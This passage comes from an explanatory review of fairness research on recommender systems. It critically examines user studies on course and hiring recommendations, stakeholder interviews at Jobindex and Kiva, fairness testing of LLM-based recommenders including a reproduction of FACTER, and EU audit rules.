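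There are several reasons to be cautious about this result. The unfairness score fell by only about 2%, so the "fair" system was not much fairer by the team's own measure. Both accuracy scores were close to zero on a scale that runs to 1. Besides debiasing, the systems differed in the sets of users they learned from, and the team removed the term favouring popular majors from the debiased system. Students may simply have found its suggestions more obscure.

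Only 18% of the students were still open to suggestions about their major. That would lower the scores of both systems, and it may also have given the gender-aware one an advantage over the other. A student who has settled on mechanical engineering will probably accept it as a suggestion, and a model that has learned only from men is more likely to suggest it to a man. To that extent, the study measured how well each system guessed decisions the students had already made.

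Deldjoo, Jannach and colleagues cite the study by Wang and colleagues when they argue that researchers know too little about what users consider fair. But Wang and colleagues asked students whether they would consider a major, not whether the suggestion was fair, and a student could easily think the suggestions fair without wanting any of them.

### Whether fair rankings lead to fairer hiring

In *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?* (2020), Sühr, Hilgard and Lakkaraju studied what employers do with a fair ranking. They tested Det-Greedy, the re-ranking algorithm from LinkedIn's field test, which fills a list from the top with the most relevant candidates while keeping each group close to a target share. LinkedIn's researchers had judged the algorithm by business measures rather than by who got hired. Sühr and colleagues set the target for women at 42%, their share of workers on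 the freelancing site TaskRabbit.

In the experiment, 1,079 online crowdworkers acted as employers. Each saw three lists, one each for moving assistance, event staffing and shopping. Each list showed ten real TaskRabbit workers, seven men and three women, under new names. Participants picked four people per list in order of preference. Depending on their group, they saw TaskRabbit's own order, a random order or the fair ranking. The table shows the percentage of first choices that went to women.

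| Job | TaskRabbit's order | Random order | Fair ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving assistance | 10.3% | 22.0% | 27.7% |
| Event staffing | 15.6% | 22.3% | 28.7% |
| Shopping | 20.7% | 24.5% | 27.8% |

The fair ranking brought women's share of first choices close to their 30% share of each list. Their share of all four picks rose less, for example from 23.3% to 28.5% in moving assistance. Random order achieved at least half of the improvement in first choices, which means much of the benefit came from removing TaskRabbit's order. The team had deliberately chosen lists in which most of the women ranked low, which left more room for improvement than a typical list would.

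Candidates' records greatly affected how often women were chosen first. In one set of candidates, most of the men had completed far more tasks than the women, and women got only 12.3% of first choices for moving jobs even under the fair ranking. In another set, where the women's records were generally better than the men's, women got 60.7%.

Gender also affected people's choices. The team repeated the experiment with the genders swapped, so that three men had the records and positions that had belonged to the three women. Under TaskRabbit's order, these men got 17.3% of first choices for moving jobs, compared with 10.3% for the women.

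Deldjoo, Jannach and colleagues summarise the study as showing that fair rankings are useful unless employers have strong gender preferences. Sühr and colleagues also conclude that such preferences, as in moving jobs, weaken the effect. The results are less clear-cut, since the gain in first choices was largest in moving jobs. The employers' preference is clearer in the total over four picks, where women still did worse in moving than in the other two jobs. Real employers might behave differently, since participants were not spending their own money or letting a stranger into their home. Still, on this evidence a fairer ranking leads to somewhat fairer hiring, which counts in favour of the metrics-based approach.

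### Why users' approval can't settle what is fair

Students in Wang and colleagues' study liked the gender-aware system better, but that doesn't by itself show that it was the fairer one. If students avoid certain majors because of stereotypes, their approval partly reflects those stereotypes. Wang and colleagues add that even an unbiased student may avoid a field for fear of discrimination at work. A woman who turns down engineering for this reason could be responding sensibly to unfair treatment elsewhere, so her refusal would be poor evidence that steering women away from engineering is fair.

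Studies with people are still essential for finding out whether an intervention works, because a recommendation can't help if everyone ignores it. They can also reveal complaints that researchers hadn't thought of. But it matters whom the researchers ask. On a hiring site, employers' satisfaction is the easiest to measure, and an employer who prefers men may be happy with a ranking that puts women at the bottom. The women have a stronger claim to be heard about that ranking, but they may never see it.

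## What did the authors recommend, and has research followed?

In *Fairness in Recommender Systems*, Deldjoo, Jannach and colleagues name four challenges for future research: defining fairness realistically, getting suitable data, handling recommendations that both sides must accept, and auditing the systems companies run. They also call for more studies with people, more research on how fairness changes over time, and more collaboration with psychologists, social scientists and experts in the areas where recommenders are used. Researchers have followed some of this advice, most clearly by asking people affected by recommenders what they consider fair.

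### Asking people what fairness means

Definitions of fairness can contradict each other. Deldjoo, Jannach and colleagues doubt that a more general definition would solve this problem, because one that works for society as a whole may not make sense for a particular service. They want definitions to reflect what users think is fair, which is hard because so few researchers ask users.

For *Mapping Stakeholder Needs to Multi-Sided Fairness in Candidate Recommendation for Algorithmic Hiring*, Kaya and Bogers (2025) interviewed 40 people connected with Jobindex, which runs Denmark's largest job portal and employs Kaya. They were 10 recruiters, 16 other employees, 9 job seekers and 5 representatives of hiring companies. Jobindex's recommender compares a vacancy with over 160,000 CVs and suggests candidates to recruiters, who contact the ones they choose.

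Each interview started with an open question about what fairness in hiring means. The interviewees then discussed invented cases, such as a search for an IT manager that puts only men at the top. Finally, they explained how they would check whether a list of 20 recommended candidates was fair.

At first, most interviewees described individual fairness, meaning that anyone with the right qualifications should have the same chance, whatever their age, gender or origin. When they had to check a list, they thought more about groups, and many wanted to compare the list with the pool of qualified people. One imagined a pool of 25 qualified candidates, five of them women, and thought it would be normal for one in five of the people contacted to be a woman.

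Kaya and Bogers match this idea to a metric called conditional demographic parity:

P(contacted | qualified, woman) = P(contacted | qualified, man)

If recruiters contact ten people from that pool, two should be women. Equal shares would require five, so recruiters would contact every qualified woman but only a quarter of the qualified men. One of the 40 interviewees fully supported equal quotas, even though equal shares are the most common target in the research that Deldjoo, Jannach and colleagues surveyed.

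This is a good reason to question the usual target, but it doesn't establish that conditional parity is right. Kaya and Bogers acknowledge that women may have had fewer chances to gain the experience a job requires. A few interviewees also counted personality or fitting in with the company's culture as qualifications, which would allow a lot of prejudice back into the recommendations. Of the 40 interviewees, 26 worked for Jobindex, and only two of the nine job seekers were women.

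The metrics that Kaya and Bogers propose don't cover some of the job seekers' requests. Three job seekers wanted feedback from employers, and one of them said a decent rejection should explain why the applicant didn't get the job. Others wanted advertisements clear enough to show whether applying was worthwhile. A site could distribute exposure perfectly without meeting either request. Kaya and Bogers have not yet tested their metrics on actual recommendations.

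Robledo Yamamoto, Mattei and colleagues (2026) did a similar study, *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems*, at Kiva, a US nonprofit through which people lend small sums, most often $25, to borrowers around the world. Kiva recommends loans on its website and by email. The researchers held workshops with nine Kiva employees and analysed the discussions using a theory from workplace research, which considers whether outcomes and procedures are fair and whether people are treated with respect.

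Most fairness metrics measure only outcomes, such as how often each loan appears. Kiva's employees were also concerned about how it presents borrowers. One expected lenders to favour a borrower whose photo shows a large, clear, smiling face. If so, two borrowers whose loans appear equally often could still have unequal chances of being funded. Employees also wanted to explain borrowers' circumstances properly, but Kiva had found that many lenders don't read long descriptions.

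They disagreed about how far Kiva should steer lenders. One suggested rotating loans the way a farmers' market moves vendors between stalls, so that everyone gets a good place at some point. Another worried about "playing God" and wanted lenders to choose between Kiva's suggestions and their own search. Giving lenders more freedom leaves Kiva less able to help borrowers whom lenders overlook.

Each workshop picked three indicators of fairness. One of the most popular was lender conversion, roughly how many people go on to lend again, which a company would track even if it had no interest in fairness. One employee argued that returning lenders allow Kiva to serve more borrowers. That is plausible, but it doesn't show that the right borrowers get the money. No borrowers or lenders took part, so the study documents what employees think would be fair to borrowers and lenders.

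Both studies do much of what Deldjoo, Jannach and colleagues asked for. In each, the researchers started with a particular service, consulted people who knew it and only then looked for metrics. The Kiva study also draws on social science and has a co-author who works at Kiva.

### Film ratings and invented demographics

Deldjoo, Jannach and colleagues describe ways to work around the lack of protected attributes in many datasets, including adding data to counteract bias and simulating users. They call these methods imperfect but fruitful. This view is in some tension with their complaint that fairness problems in the literature often seem artificial. Researchers can use simulated users to help test an algorithm, but not to find out whether a real service treats anyone unfairly.

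Newer research on the fairness of recommenders built on large language models still relies heavily on film ratings. These systems can generate recommendations directly from a written description of a person's tastes. *Rethinking Fairness in LLM-Based Recommender Systems* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists the datasets used in fairness studies of these systems. Eighteen of the studies use some version of the MovieLens film ratings, and 12 of those use MovieLens-1M. Three use job data from CareerBuilder and two use insurance data.

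MovieLens-1M does record gender, age and occupation, but results about films may not carry over to jobs or insurance.

One common test changes a personal detail in the request. For example, a researcher asks for films on behalf of a woman, repeats the request for a man with the same tastes, and compares the lists using Jaccard similarity:

similarity = items on both lists ÷ different items on the two lists combined

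If two lists of ten share six films, they contain 14 different films, and the similarity is 6 ÷ 14, or about 0.43. Ma and colleagues warn that different lists are not necessarily unfair, because they may reflect real differences in preference. They describe an alternative, which Deldjoo has helped develop since the survey, that checks whether one group gets less useful recommendations. This comes closer to measuring harm, but it requires knowing what people want.

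A method called FACTER, which Fayyazi and colleagues proposed in 2025, illustrates both the data problem and the difficulty of interpreting changed output. It aims to make a language model's recommendations fairer without retraining the model. FACTER compares users who have similar histories but differ in gender, age or occupation, and gives each user's recommendations a score:

score = prediction error + 0.7 × largest difference from similar users' recommendations

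It first sets a threshold that 90% of a sample of cases meet. After that, any score above the threshold counts as a fairness violation, and FACTER responds in two ways. If the same pattern recurs, it adds an instruction to the model's prompt, such as to avoid recommending romance films to women. It also adjusts the threshold:

new threshold = 0.95 × old threshold + 0.05 × score

A violation by definition has a score above the old threshold, so each one raises the threshold and makes later scores less likely to count as violations. The number of violations can therefore fall even if the recommendations get no fairer.

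In *Reproducing FACTER*, Miró López-Feliu, van Loo and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters by also counting violations against a fixed threshold. They compared FACTER with an ordinary prompt and with a prompt that asks for fair recommendations. The table shows the average number of violations over three runs in which the model could suggest any title.

| Method and threshold | MovieLens-1M | Amazon films and TV |
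|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt, fixed threshold | 42.7 | 107.7 |
| Prompt asking for fairness, fixed threshold | 41.0 | 91.3 |
| FACTER, fixed threshold | 35.3 | 110.7 |
| FACTER, moving threshold | 9.0 | 3.0 |

Most of the apparent improvement came from the moving threshold. On the Amazon data, FACTER did slightly worse than the ordinary prompt when the threshold stayed fixed.

The Amazon data also contain no demographic information, so Miró López-Feliu and colleagues followed earlier work and randomly assigned users a gender, age group and occupation in the proportions found in MovieLens-1M. They acknowledge that the results measure how stable the recommendations are when these labels change, and cannot show how the system treats actual women or older people.

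The rule about romance films is also hard to justify as a fairness measure. A woman who has watched many romance films may well want more of them, and it isn't clear whom the rule protects.

One limitation of the reproduction is that FACTER's recommendations were much less accurate than in the original study, with an NDCG of 0.029 on MovieLens-1M compared with 0.445. Miró López-Feliu and colleagues attribute the gap partly to missing details about how Fayyazi and colleagues decided which recommendations counted as correct. But when the team made the recommendations far more accurate by giving the model a fixed list of 40 items to rank, the moving threshold still accounted for most of the drop in violations.

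### When both sides have to accept

The third challenge is reciprocal recommendation, where a match requires both sides to agree, as on dating and job sites. If a job site recommends the same outstanding candidate to 50 employers, at most one can hire her full-time, and other good candidates may not hear from any employer.

Deldjoo, Jannach and colleagues cite a 2019 proposal by Xia and colleagues based on Walrasian equilibrium, an economic term for a market in which prices lead buyers to want exactly as much as sellers offer. Xia and colleagues treat one side of a matching site as buyers and the other as sellers, and give every seller the same price. Under their approach, recommendations are fair if they balance demand with supply and account for how well people suit each other and how evenly the system serves them. In the example, the site would direct many of the 50 employers to other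 suitable candidates.

Giving every seller the same price involves a judgment about what is fair. Someone could object that the outstanding candidate has earned more attention, or that employers deserve to see the best person available. Deldjoo, Jannach and colleagues don't settle this, but they suggest drawing more on game theory, including the study of cooperation and of situations where one side can gain without the other losing.

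The interviews by Kaya and Bogers give some evidence of what the two sides want. One recruiter thought it unfair to waste candidates' time on jobs they wouldn't be interviewed for, so more exposure isn't always a benefit. Two sales managers wanted small companies to reach the same qualified candidates as large ones, and one suspected that recruiters work harder for famous brands. Kaya and Bogers define fairness separately for job seekers and companies, but give no rule for when the definitions conflict.

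### Getting access to company systems

Auditing here means examining whether a system is lawful, ethical and safe. Outsiders can try this by creating test accounts that differ in one respect, such as gender, and comparing what each account sees. Krafft and colleagues tried to study Facebook's News Feed with automated accounts. Deldjoo, Jannach and colleagues report that the platform banned those accounts, and conclude that policy should require companies to cooperate with audits, since they may not do so voluntarily.

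When Deldjoo, Jannach and colleagues wrote the survey, the EU's Digital Services Act was still a draft. The Act as adopted in 2022 requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. They must also assess the risks their services pose to fundamental rights, including non-discrimination, and consider how their recommenders contribute to those risks. Researchers approved by a national regulator can access internal data to study such risks.

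This provides much of what the authors wanted, though the Act did not result from their survey. For fairness researchers, it still has gaps. Auditors check whether a company meets its legal duties, but the Act doesn't define a fair recommendation. Access to data doesn't by itself include permission to run test accounts. Services with fewer than 45 million users are exempt from these duties, so a job portal that serves only Denmark would never be covered.

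The EU AI Act treats algorithmic hiring as a high-risk use. Kaya and Bogers plan to use their interviews to design regular audits for Jobindex, and to apply the same metrics to the recommender and to recruiters' own choices. This would help show whether an unfair shortlist comes from the software or the recruiters. The legal pressure to do this has eased for now. The EU has postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 at the earliest, according to "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (The National Law Review, July 2026).

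### Studies with people and over time

Offline experiments still dominate at least one part of the field, research on calibration. *Calibrated Recommendations* (Corrêa da Silva and Jannach, 2025) reviewed 53 papers, some of them concerned with fairness. Only five involved people: four user studies and one field test. Almost every paper used film data. Deldjoo, Jannach and colleagues had found a similarly low proportion of studies with people in fairness research. The two surveys cover different topics and overlapping years, so comparing them can't establish a trend, but it gives no sign of a shift towards such studies.

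Corrêa da Silva had earlier proposed calibration as a way to make recommendations fairer, and Deldjoo, Jannach and colleagues cited that work as an example when they questioned the link between calibration and fairness. In the 2025 survey, Corrêa da Silva and Jannach are more cautious, noting that calibration on a job platform could reduce or maintain an existing bias, depending on the data and context.

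The largest of the four user studies, by Alves and colleagues, had 500 participants and tested a system that recommended more low-budget films and fewer blockbusters. According to Corrêa da Silva and Jannach, a well-tuned version of the system influenced what people chose without making them think the recommendations were worse. Participants reported noticing that fairness had improved only when the system explained it to them.

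This makes sense, because someone who sees a single list can't tell how often a film appears on everyone else's. Corrêa da Silva and Jannach conclude that the interface should tell users about fairness. But the finding makes users' reports of fairness harder to interpret, since people who have just read that a list is fairer may repeat what they read. A company could presumably get similar answers with a false explanation.

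In the one field test, Klimashevskaia and colleagues used calibration in a live service to promote less popular items, and users clicked on recommendations about as often as before. This is encouraging, because offline experiments often find that calibration makes recommendations less accurate. However, Corrêa da Silva and Jannach point out that field tests often last only a few weeks, which makes long-term effects hard to predict.

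Recommenders learn from behaviour they influence, so the effects of a fairness intervention can build up over time, and the right intervention may change too. Deldjoo, Jannach and colleagues recommend studying these changes with simulations, since a live test could take years. The usual weakness of simulations is that researchers must decide in advance how the simulated people behave.

In *Recommender Systems for Good (RS4Good)* (2024), Jannach, Said and colleagues call for a broader change in what the field works on. They argue that researchers should do more than prevent harm, and should build systems whose main purpose is to benefit society. For example, a social network might be designed from the start to show people a balance of political views, rather than just limit hateful posts to protect its reputation. They also suggest work on health, education and saving energy, and call for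 long-term studies with people and collaboration across disciplines.

The survey's discussion of education shows why long-term studies matter. A system that recommends courses where a student will probably get good grades may recommend only easy ones. It would look successful in the short term, but only a longer study could show whether the student had learned more.

A recommender with a socially useful purpose can still be unfair. A fitness recommender that relies on expensive watches might improve its users' health but do nothing for people who can't afford one. Socially useful systems may also go without proper testing. Jannach and colleagues describe a system that uses wearable sensors to recommend ways to become happier, and note that nobody had evaluated it with real users.
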